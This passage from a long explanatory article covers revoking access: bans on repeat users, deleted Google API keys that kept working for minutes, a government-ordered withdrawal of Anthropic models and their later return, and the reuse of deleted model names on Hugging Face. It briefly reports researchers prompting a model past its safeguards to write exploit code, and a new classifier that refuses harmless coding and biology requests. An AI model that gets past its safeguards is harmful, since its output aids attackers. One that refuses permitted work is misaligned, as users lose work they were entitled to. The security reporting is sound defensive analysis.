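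| Verified identity | An identity document, sometimes with a photograph of the face | People without documents, or whose documents the check misreads |

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Account deactivated after 6 hours* says that another account created with the same email domain, the part after the @ sign, was also deleted or locked immediately. If OpenAI does match accounts this way, banning one employee could lock out everyone at a small company. OpenAI lets one phone number verify the first API key for up to three accounts, and deleting an account does not reset that limit.

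Combining details reduces mistakes but also lets more banned users through. Suppose 500 banned people try to return to a service while 10 million other people open accounts. Matching payment cards recognises 60% of the banned people and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. Matching devices recognises 50% and wrongly matches one in 1,000. If the two methods err independently, the results are:

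| The service blocks a new account if | Banned people blocked | Others blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The card matches | 300 | 1,000 |
| The device matches | 250 | 10,000 |
| Either matches | 400 | about 11,000 |
| Both match | 150 | 1 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the errors are not independent. Family members often share both a card and a computer, so a service that requires both to match would still block some of the banned person's relatives.

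Chance matches also increase roughly in proportion to the number of banned users a service checks newcomers against. This supports O'Leary's promise to give priority to the highest-risk offenders. A company that looks only for the few people it banned over violence can act on weaker matches than one that looks for everybody it banned for spam. The company can also send a weak match to a reviewer, along with the old file, instead of blocking the account, but the reviewer may then read the private conversations of someone who merely borrowed a banned person's laptop.

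Verified identity is the most reliable of these links, but the service would have to check everyone to keep out a few banned people. OpenAI already checks the identity or age of some users. It explains in *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* that users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to complete the check and that processing may take a few days. Users who miss the deadline lose access even if they have done nothing harmful. If every user had to show a document, some would stop asking about illness or abuse, and thieves would have a strong reason to try to steal the company's records.

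An age check alone doesn't make a ban on a person enforceable either. If the company records only that a user is over 18 and discards the document, it can't compare that document with the next applicant's. To enforce the ban, it would have to keep some record of each banned person's identity for as long as the ban lasts.

Wrongly banning a person also does more damage than wrongly closing an account. An innocent user who loses one account may be able to open another, but one who is barred from holding any account can return only if an appeal succeeds.

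### What OpenAI has changed since February

OpenAI now says in its published enforcement policy that it may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts, and take steps to detect and stop the opening of new ones (*Our commitment to community safety*, 28 April 2026, excerpted by The AI Brief). These measures would cover the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account whether the shooter opened it before or after the ban. But the policy describes only what OpenAI may do, and the company does not appear to have published figures on how often it finds a banned user's other accounts.

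OpenAI may publish some figures soon. It has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The report is due early in the year and will cover the second half of 2026, including how well the company's safeguards work, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026).

The number of repeat violators caught could rise because detection had improved or because more banned people were coming back, so OpenAI could not judge the system by that number alone. It could learn more by searching for other accounts held by people it had banned for violence and later heard about from another source, such as the police or a victim, and counting how many of those accounts its system had missed. These people may be few and are not typical of all banned users, but the count would include failures like the one in Tumbler Ridge, which a list of successful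 detections leaves out.

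## Deleted Google API keys that kept working

In tests published in May 2026, the security company Aikido found that Google's servers kept accepting some API keys for many minutes after their owners had deleted them. Revoking a key should be easier than banning a person, because the server only has to check whether the key is still valid, not work out who sent the request.

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, describes ten trials over two days. In each trial, Aikido created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, with a range from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23. Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

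Aikido then ran five more trials from rented machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia, with all the machines using the same deleted key at the same time. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the United States succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon could not explain the pattern from outside Google, and noted that a machine in Singapore does not necessarily connect to Google servers in Singapore.

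The delay depended on the type of key. Keys for Google Maps and BigQuery, a data analysis service, kept working after deletion, as did keys for Google's Gemini models. But a newer kind of Gemini key stopped working in about a minute, and the keys of *service accounts*, accounts for programs instead of people, stopped in about 5 seconds. Google therefore already had faster ways to revoke credentials on a large scale.

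Google nevertheless closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". According to the security company Bitdefender, Google classed the delay as intended behaviour that was infeasible to change. On 22 May, the day after Aikido published, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its highest priority. It does not appear to have announced a completed fix since.

### Why a server accepts a deleted key

Leon attributes the delay to *eventual consistency*, a design in which a change reaches a company's servers gradually. Google has not published the details of how it checks API keys, but a common arrangement would produce results like Aikido's:

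1. The owner deletes the key, and the main database marks the key's record as deleted.
2. The database sends the change to its copies in other regions, and some copies receive it later than others.
3. Just before the change reaches one of these copies, a server asks that copy about the key. The copy still lists the key as valid, and the server keeps this answer in a *cache*, a local store of recent answers.
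4. A request arrives with the deleted key. The server finds the answer in its cache and accepts the request without asking the database again.
5. The cached answer expires. The server asks again, receives the updated record and refuses the key from then on.

Servers reach the last step at different times. A thief's repeated requests go to different servers, so some succeed while others fail.

Companies accept this risk because permissions change far less often than servers check them, so a cached answer is nearly always still correct. *Zanzibar* (2019), by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and many other Google services. In one week of December 2018, it handled up to 4.2 million permission checks a second, but at most about 25,000 changes a second.

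Google's console, the web page where customers manage their keys, reports success at the first of the five steps. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys* describes deletion as an operation that marks the key as DELETED and then returns "done". The console then removes the key from view and displays the message, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." At that point the key's record is marked as deleted, but some servers still accept the key. To make the message true, Google would have to wait until every server had confirmed that it refused the key, and a single crashed server could delay the confirmation. Adding a warning that the key may work for another half hour would be much easier.

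The console's usage graph shows the owner any successful requests made with the deleted key. But Google groups refused requests from all of the project's deleted keys under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so an investigator can't tell whether they came from a thief or from a forgotten program that still uses an old key.

A deleted key can also be restored for 30 days. This helps someone who deleted the wrong key, but a colleague who notices only that a program has stopped working could restore a key that someone else deleted because it had leaked. The sample record in Google Cloud's documentation includes the time of deletion but no field for the reason.

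### An upper bound on the delay

The propagation delay can have up to three parts, one after another:

propagation delay ≤ copying time + cache lifetime + remaining token lifetime

The copying time is the longest a deletion takes to reach every copy of the database. The cache lifetime is the longest a server reuses an answer before checking the database again. The remaining token lifetime matters if the holder of a key can exchange it for a token that servers accept without checking the database. It is the longest that any of these tokens stays valid after the last server stops issuing them.

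Suppose the copying time is 2 minutes, the cache lifetime is 5 minutes and tokens last an hour. An administrator deletes a key at 12:00. The last copy receives the change at 12:02, but a server that checked that copy just before then keeps accepting the key until 12:07. Just before 12:07, a thief uses that server to exchange the key for a token, which works until 13:07. The bound is therefore 67 minutes, of which the token adds 60. With five-minute tokens, it would be 12 minutes. If programs send the key itself with every request, as they do with the Google keys that Aikido tested, there is no token lifetime to add and the bound is 7 minutes.

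These figures are invented, because Google has not published its own. Aikido measured the total delay for Google's keys, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of it came from copying and how much from caches.

The longest of Aikido's ten trials, at 23 minutes, doesn't set an upper bound on how long a deleted key can keep working. If all trials are alike, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting longer than the first ten. Aikido may also have missed some late successes, since a thief who sent more requests might have found a server that still accepted the key after 23 minutes. Leon's advice to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation allows some margin, but it is a rule of thumb.

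The formula also depends on conditions that can fail. If a broken connection cuts off one copy of the database, the copying time has no limit unless servers stop using copies that haven't been updated for a while. If one cache fills itself from another, both lifetimes count. Zanzibar has caches at several levels but avoids this problem by labelling each cached answer with the time of the permission data it was based on. The formula also applies only to accepting new requests, and a job that a server accepted earlier may run longer.

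A thief can also use the delay to get access that continues after the deleted key stops working. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, worked for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. The owner has to find and revoke those credentials separately. Even a delay of a few seconds may therefore be too long for a key that can create other keys.

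### How many requests get through

The number of successful requests is roughly the request rate times the length of the window times the share that servers accept. At 4 requests a second, a thief sends 3,840 requests in 16 minutes. About 1,880 succeed if servers accept 49% of them, the median Aikido measured from America and Europe, and about 840 succeed at the 22% measured from Asia.

A thief has no reason to limit their request rate as Aikido did, so the table assumes 100 requests a second. It also assumes an acceptance rate of 49% in every row. Aikido didn't publish acceptance rates for the types of key that stop working sooner, so the rows for those keys show only the effect of a shorter window.

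| Credential | Window | Requests sent | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard API key, longest trial | 23 minutes | 138,000 | about 67,600 |
| Standard API key, median trial | 16 minutes | 96,000 | about 47,000 |
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | 6,000 | about 2,900 |
| Service account key | 5 seconds | 500 | about 250 |

Limits on a customer's usage could lower all of these numbers, but a thief who wants one confidential file needs only one successful request. If each request independently has just a 5% chance of reaching a server that still accepts the key, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At 4 requests a second, sending 60 requests takes 15 seconds.

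The financial damage is probably smaller in most cases. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, collected customers' accounts of thefts in *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key's theft. At that average rate, 23 minutes would cost about $650. A thief who notices that some requests have begun to fail may speed up, though. Spending limits won't necessarily prevent a large bill either, since Bitdefender reports that the caps for Google's higher Gemini tiers range from $20,000 to $100,000 or more.

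### What faster revocation costs

Engineers have several ways to shorten the delay, and each one costs some speed or makes the service depend on another component.

| Remedy | What it shortens | Cost in speed | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Remaining token lifetime | Programs must keep renewing their credentials | Programs lose access if they can't renew in time |
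| A check of the main database on every request | Copying time and cache lifetime | Every request waits for the answer | Requests fail when the database is out of reach |
| Pushed revocation notices | Copying time and cache lifetime | Almost none for each request | A server that misses notices must refuse requests or risk accepting deleted keys |
| Consistency tokens | The age of permission data used for recently changed content | Some checks need fresh data from far away | Those checks fail if the fresh data is out of reach |

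Short-lived credentials are the easiest to adopt, and Google favours them. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 3 March 2026 Google Cloud called long-lived credentials "a top security risk for unauthorized access". DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* also recommends temporary credentials over fixed keys for most programs on Google's cloud. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the service that issues the credentials. If 100,000 programs renew every hour, it handles about 28 renewals a second, but if they renew every five minutes, it handles about 333. Shorter lifetimes also make outages more harmful. If the issuing service fails for 20 minutes, about a third of programs with one-hour credentials lose access, assuming that they renew at evenly spread times and only on expiry. With five-minute credentials, every program loses access within five minutes. Revocations of a program's right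 to renew must also still reach the issuing service.

Checking the main database on every request would remove almost all of the delay. Pang and colleagues rejected this for Zanzibar because it would require slow trips between regions and reduce availability. In their measurements, the slowest 5% of checks took more than about 9 milliseconds when Zanzibar could use slightly older data, but more than 60 milliseconds when the request required data from the last ten seconds. That difference matters to a search page that checks hundreds of documents before displaying results, but much less to an AI service, where one check precedes a model response that may take several seconds.

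The loss of availability is harder to accept. If servers can reach the database 99.9% of the time, they can't check keys for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Google had a longer failure of this kind on 12 June 2025, when its Service Control system crashed around the world and many Google services returned errors for up to three hours (TrustLayer, *Google Cloud Major Outage*, 2025). Service Control handles authorization, policies and usage limits for every API request, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025).

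After the outage, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check can't run, according to a copy of its incident report that Ventrata posted. That is sensible for a usage limit, since a customer who exceeds it for an hour does little harm. But if Google applied the same rule to checks of whether a key is valid, a deleted key could start working again during an outage. In the report, Google doesn't specify which checks will fail open.

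With pushed notices, the database sends every server a message when someone deletes a key, and each server removes the key from its cache. This avoids a database query for each request. Zanzibar has a similar feature, called Watch, which streams permission changes to programs in near real time. Watch is meant to keep search indexes current, but its regular heartbeats would also be useful for revocation. Each heartbeat gives the time up to which the program's list of changes is complete. A server that had received no heartbeat for 30 seconds might have missed a deletion, so it could check the database directly or refuse requests until the stream resumed.

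A fast channel spreads errors as quickly as revocations. The June 2025 outage began with a policy change that contained blank fields. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the change reached every region within seconds and triggered a fault in code that Google had introduced one region at a time. The gradual rollout hadn't exposed the fault because no policy had yet used that code. A revocation channel would be safer if servers accepted only messages consisting of a key's identifier and a notice of its deletion. Even then, a mistaken deletion would cut off a legitimate customer everywhere at once.

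Zanzibar's consistency tokens address a narrower problem, which Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob was removed. Similarly, if Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it, a server that ignores the order of these two events may show Bob the documents.

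Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a *zookie*, which contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service checks Charlie's permission against the latest data and receives a zookie, which it stores with the new version. When Bob tries to open that version, the service sends the zookie with its permission check. Zanzibar may then use any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the zookie. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so any such copy includes the removal.

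The method is fast because most documents are old, so about 99% of Zanzibar's checks could use data that was already nearby. But zookies don't limit how long a revoked user can read content that hasn't changed. AuthZed's *Consistency is the key to performance and safety* makes the same point about the company's own product, which builds on Zanzibar's design. It says the new enemy problem concerns changes made to a document after someone has lost access.

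If a Gemini key were stolen, zookies could protect files the owner uploads after deleting the key, but not files uploaded earlier. They wouldn't stop a thief from running the model at the owner's expense, since that doesn't require stored content. Google could timestamp each deletion and require every later check to use data at least that recent, but then every server would have to receive the timestamp promptly, which is the same task as pushing a revocation notice.

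Pushed notices with heartbeats look like the best basis for revoking an AI service's keys, with a direct check for risky actions such as creating new credentials. Short-lived credentials would limit the damage when a notice fails to arrive. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential is "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of its discovery. Of the credentials that Aikido tested, only service account keys clearly stopped working quickly enough to be dead by then. A standard key that some servers refuse after a minute and others accept for another 22 minutes could also count as "dying".

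Owners sometimes have a faster option that stops more than they intend. In October 2026 the hosting company Railway disclosed a security incident that may have exposed customers' Google service account keys. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) notes that disabling the whole service account can stop access immediately, but also interrupts every program that uses it. This over-revocation may be worth a few hours of disruption if a thief is already copying data.

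### Maps keys that gained access to Gemini

Owners have to know that a key is dangerous before they can decide to revoke it for that reason. In February 2026, three months before the Aikido tests, Truffle Security published Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. It showed that thousands of keys had gained access to Gemini though their owners had never chosen to grant it.

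Google had long told developers that its API keys were not secrets. A company that wanted a map on its website pasted a key into the page's public code, mainly to identify which project Google should bill. By default, the key worked for every service switched on in that project. If a developer later switched on the Gemini API in the same project, the public Maps key worked for Gemini too, and Google didn't warn the owner. Anyone who copied the key from the website could then read files that the project had uploaded to Gemini, or run the model at the project's expense.

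Truffle Security searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. One Google key had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

In terms of the travel agency example, nobody changed the key or the list of people who held it. But the key's access also depended on the project's list of active services, and adding a service to that list widened the access of every unrestricted key at once. The same mechanism could undo a revocation. A company might switch Gemini off for a project because a key has leaked, but leave the key in place because it also runs the maps on the company's website. If a developer switches Gemini on again a year later, the leaked key regains its access, even if the developer has never heard of the leak.

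Google first judged the behaviour to be intended, as it later did with slow deletion. It reclassified the report as a bug after Leon supplied examples from Google's own websites. In December 2025 it began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini, and on 19 June 2026 the Gemini API started rejecting all unrestricted standard keys, according to Truffle Security. Google announced that from September 2026 the API would accept only a new type, *auth keys*, which by default work only for Gemini. These appear to be the newer keys that stopped working within about a minute in Aikido's tests.

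If Google has carried out that plan, a leaked Maps key no longer gives access to Gemini, and the long deletion delay no longer affects Gemini customers. But the plan covers only the Gemini API. Aikido found the same delay in standard keys for Maps and BigQuery, so owners of those keys still need a fix, and Google has not yet announced one.

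## Withdrawing a model: Claude Fable 5 and deleted names on Hugging Face

An AI company can stop everyone from using a model by refusing all requests for it, without changing any accounts or keys. This works only if the model runs on servers that the company or its partners control, because people can still run copies they have downloaded. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two hosted models in one evening on the orders of the US government. The public version returned less than three weeks later.

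### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

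When the US government learned of this, it issued an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

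Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, deliberately revoking more access than the directive required. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the directive took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. US citizens therefore lost access along with the people the directive covered.

To measure the shutdown, the software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API about once a minute until it failed (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The table combines his results with notices copied by two pages of the monitoring site IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The second page gives no time zone, so the time for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, assumes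 UTC, which IsDown uses elsewhere.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts "We've suspended access" on its status page |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude.ai and Claude Code apps |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models |
| 9:58 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
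| 9:59 pm | Anthropic's API refuses the script's next request |

Willison therefore lost API access about 4 hours and 37 minutes after the directive arrived. Anthropic may have spent much of that time reading the letter, deciding what to do and preparing the change. It has not published when it recorded its decision, so the exact propagation delay is unknown. If it had recorded the decision by the time it posted the status notice, the delay was more than an hour. Either way, the notice was premature, like the message in Google's console that a deleted key no longer works.

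One user's log isn't enough to date the whole shutdown. Willison's script used one account and one route to the model. Anthropic may have switched off groups of servers or customers in turn, so other people could have lost access earlier or later. He didn't report when the apps stopped working for him, and AWS customers reached the model through a different company's servers. His published log also ends with the first refusal, so it doesn't show whether another request a minute later would have succeeded, as often happened with Google's deleted keys. Dating the shutdown properly would require Anthropic's and every reseller's records of the last request that Fable 5 answered.

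### Everywhere the model was on offer

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 directly in its own apps and API. It also sold the model through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which have their own customers and controls. According to the AWS notice, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The notice doesn't show when AWS finished.

Other companies had built the model into their products. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered Fable 5 in ten places, including code editors, a command-line tool and a phone app, and GitHub (2026) suspended it in all of them on 12 June. The web-hosting company Netlify runs a gateway that forwards customers' requests to AI models. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), it posted a notice at 4:25 am Eastern time on 13 June that requests for Fable 5 were failing. A gateway can't keep a withdrawn model available, because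 the provider refuses the forwarded requests, but its customers may see unexplained errors for hours before anyone posts a notice.

A shutdown is most likely to miss routes that nobody remembers, such as a test system that reaches the model through a reseller under another name. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for the suspended models in their integrations, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to ask whether any supplier might still be sending traffic to those models. It also recommended recording when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one.

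Withdrawing a model can also stop sessions that are already running. An agent usually sends the model a new request for each step of its task, so its next step fails even if the session stays open. A response already in progress might still finish, and the model's provider can't stop a tool call that the agent has already made.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally resumes a saved session with the model it was using before. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that if that model has since been retired, or the customer's organisation has blocked it, Claude Code chooses a model from the user's current settings instead. The user may then continue an old task with a different model.

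### Fixed names, aliases and fallback

When a provider withdraws a model, whether a program stops depends partly on the name it uses for the model. A *fixed version name* always refers to the same model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the *weights* (the numbers the model learned in training) behind a name such as "claude-opus-4-8" never change, and that an updated version gets a new name. An *alias* refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In Claude Code, the alias "opus" can refer to different versions depending on whether the customer uses Anthropic's API or a cloud reseller.

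A request for a fixed model version fails once that version is withdrawn. Willison's script received error 404, the standard web code for "not found", with a message to use Opus 4.8. He could read the message, but an unattended program would have stopped unless someone had written code to handle the error.

An alias can let work continue when a model is withdrawn. Claude Code's alias "best" selects a Fable model if the customer has access to one, and otherwise the same model as "opus". If the alias behaved this way in June, users who had chosen it would have moved automatically to Opus when Fable 5 was withdrawn and back when it returned.

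A software update can also turn a fixed name into an alias. For people who connect directly to Anthropic's API, Claude Code 2.1.257 and later versions replace a saved personal choice of "claude-fable-5" with the alias "fable", which normally points to the newer Fable 5.1. The program displays "(auto-updated)" once. This is a small change compared with reactivating retired software, but someone who had tested Fable 5 for a particular job would now be using a different model.

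Companies face a similar problem when they decide which models their staff may use. In Claude Code, an administrator who allows "claude-fable-5" also allows later versions whose names begin that way. The table shows how four possible rules treat three versions.

| Company's rule | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow "claude-fable-5" | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Allow "claude-fable-5", exact matches only | allowed | blocked | blocked |
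| Allow all Fable models, but deny "claude-fable-5-1" | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Allow "claude-fable-5-1" | blocked | allowed | blocked |

The exact-match rule suits a company that tests every version before allowing it, while the deny rule suits one that has found a fault in a single version and trusts the next. Claude Code versions before 2.1.283 ignore both rules, so an administrator who relies on either also has to set a minimum version. Otherwise, staff with an older copy can keep using the blocked model.

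*Fallback* means sending a request to another model when the first is unavailable or refuses it. It keeps services running but can override a customer's own restrictions. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, and on Google Cloud's equivalent, Claude Code switches to another model if the customer loses access partway through a session. It then skips any model the customer's organisation has excluded. But when it checks for available models at startup, it skips excluded models only if the administrator has turned on a second setting. Without that setting, staff could end up using a model their company has banned because a provider withdrew a different one.

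Fallback can also hide a withdrawal. Claude Code warns users when it replaces the model they requested with a newer version, but it omits the warning when it returns structured data to another program. That program must check the usage record to find out which model ran. Greenberg Traurig also pointed out that a replacement may need its own review, since a company may have promised its customers to handle their data in a certain way or to validate any model before using it.

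If many customers fall back to the same model, they may overload it. At 10:03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison's script failed, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the model it had just told users to switch to. The status history on IsDown (2026) gives no cause. At least one Claude model had elevated errors almost every day that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### How Fable 5 came back

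The return was deliberate and came in two stages. On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, lifted the export controls in a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

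Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. The government could approve it for a short list of known organisations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The first stage therefore avoided the problem that had forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone.

Between the shutdown and the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well it would stop a different one. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

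The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints within days that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the web-hosting company Vercel that this was the same model as in June with updated classifiers, and suggested listing other models for Vercel's gateway to try if Anthropic refused a request. Anthropic's guarantee for fixed names covers the weights but not the classifiers and routing around them, so a customer who used the same fixed name before and after the shutdown got the same weights with a stricter filter.

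Anthropic argued that the original directive was a mistake, but the restoration doesn't establish whether it was. The company tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who knew about the technique. But that result covers only what Amazon reported, and the government may have worried about what else a bypass could unlock in a more capable model. According to Anthropic, the government gave no specific details of its concern in the directive, so outsiders can't weigh its case against the company's.

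Anthropic restored access on its own apps and API first, on 1 July, and promised to re-enable the cloud resellers "as quickly as possible". Vercel and GitHub restored the model the same day. A copy of GitHub's announcement is on traeai (2026).

At least one reseller restored access quickly, though only on some routes. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes tests at 3:50 pm Japan time on 1 July (2:50 am Eastern). Bedrock listed Fable 5 as active in five regions. Requests from Virginia succeeded through the US route, but all three through the global route ended in server errors. A request from Tokyo failed with a message about data retention settings. A separate Bedrock service returned error 404 in all five regions. Classmethod hadn't tested that service before the shutdown, so it may never have offered Fable 5.

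A model listed as active may therefore fail on some routes, and a model listed as suspended may still answer some requests. The second problem is much more serious, because a single working route can defeat a revocation, while a customer whose route fails during a restoration can wait or try another.

Fable 5 disappeared again for 71 minutes on 17 July, this time by accident. According to Pingoru (2026), users couldn't select it in Anthropic's apps because it was wrongly set to require usage credits, the prepaid balance for extra use. Anthropic fixed the error, but some users may have had to restart their apps before the model reappeared.

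### Reports that it was already back

In mid-June some websites reported that Fable 5 had already returned. One, the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, stated as fact that Anthropic had restored the model around 18 or 19 June, then withdrew the claim on 22 June. Its correction, *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026), adds that some versions of the story included new access controls based on nationality, and that the consultancy could not substantiate any of this. Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

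Later evidence is consistent with the correction. On 23 June, The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) still described the models as suspended, and the government didn't approve even a limited return of Mythos 5 until 26 June.

The origin of the story isn't clear, but several things could have led to a rumour. Anthropic was negotiating with the government, and prediction-market odds of a return in the United States by 1 July were roughly 58% to 67%. Pingoru also shows that Netlify marked its Fable 5 incident as "resolved" on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model returned. Netlify may only have meant that it had nothing further to report, but a reader or a program could easily have concluded that Fable 5 was working again.

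None of these reports could bring the model back, since every request still had to pass a server that refused it.

### Models that people have downloaded

Many developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and Hugging Face is the best-known site for sharing them. If a developer deletes a model there, new users can no longer download it from that page, but existing copies keep working. People who run a copy on their own computers send no requests to the developer, so the developer has no enforcement point where it could refuse them. It can only announce a fault and ask people to stop using the model.

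Deleting a published model can also create a danger. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Itay Saraf and Ofir Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that strangers could take over the names of deleted models while cloud companies and thousands of software projects were still using them.

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part name, made up of its author's name and its title. When an author deleted their account, anybody could register the author's name. The new owner could then publish a different model under the same two-part name, and a program that loaded the model by name would receive the new one.

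Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an invented organisation, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that load the model start to fail, which warns their owners. The owners get no such warning if another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update the name. If a stranger later registers the name DentalAI and publishes a model with the old title, the redirection ends and dental clinics receive the stranger's model without seeing an error.

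The fault also affected people who never visited Hugging Face, because other companies copy its listings into their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Google's catalogue still displayed a green mark showing that Google had verified that the model could run on its service. Google had checked the deleted model, but the catalogue attached the mark to the model's name, and a customer using that name could now get a different model.

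To prove the risk was real, Saraf and Balassiano registered an abandoned name from each catalogue and published a replacement model containing their own code under each name. Both cloud services ran the code when the researchers deployed the models. On Google's service, the code reached only a dedicated environment with limited access. On Microsoft's, it had the same permissions as the service running the model, which could have given an intruder initial access to a customer's account. The researchers later removed their code from both models.

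Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose author accounts no longer exist and prevents customers from deploying them. This protects customers if Google finds the model before someone else claims the deleted name. It doesn't help software projects that load models directly from Hugging Face. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained.

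Hugging Face could fix the fault at its source by never giving a deleted name to anyone else, which would amount to a deny record for the name. The drawback would be small, since a newcomer who wanted a deleted name would only have to choose another.

Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific *revision* as well as a name, or by keeping their own copy of a model they have already checked. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a long code that depends on the content of the files, so a stranger's model doesn't have the same code and the request fails. The table compares both methods with using the name alone, for a computer that has not already stored the model.

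| How a program loads the model | After the author deletes it | After a stranger reuses the name |
|---|---|---|
| By name | Loading fails | The stranger's model runs |
| By name and revision | Loading fails | Loading fails |
| From the user's own copy | The original model runs | The original model runs |

For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and keeping a copy, because nobody else can change or remove that copy. But the copy also remains usable even if the developer withdraws the model for a good reason. If DentalAI had deleted its model because it missed cavities in children, clinics that loaded it by name and revision would have seen an error and perhaps asked why. Clinics with their own copies would have kept using it, so they need someone to check periodically whether the developer has withdrawn the model and why.

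## Switched-off software that came back: Knight Capital, Tay and Grok

Withdrawn software can also return on computers that a company fully controls, if the company switched it off but left it in place. This happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, at Microsoft in 2016 and at Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2025. Knight's program wasn't an AI system, but its failure is the best documented, because a regulator investigated it. The explanations for the other two failures come from Microsoft and xAI themselves.

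### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

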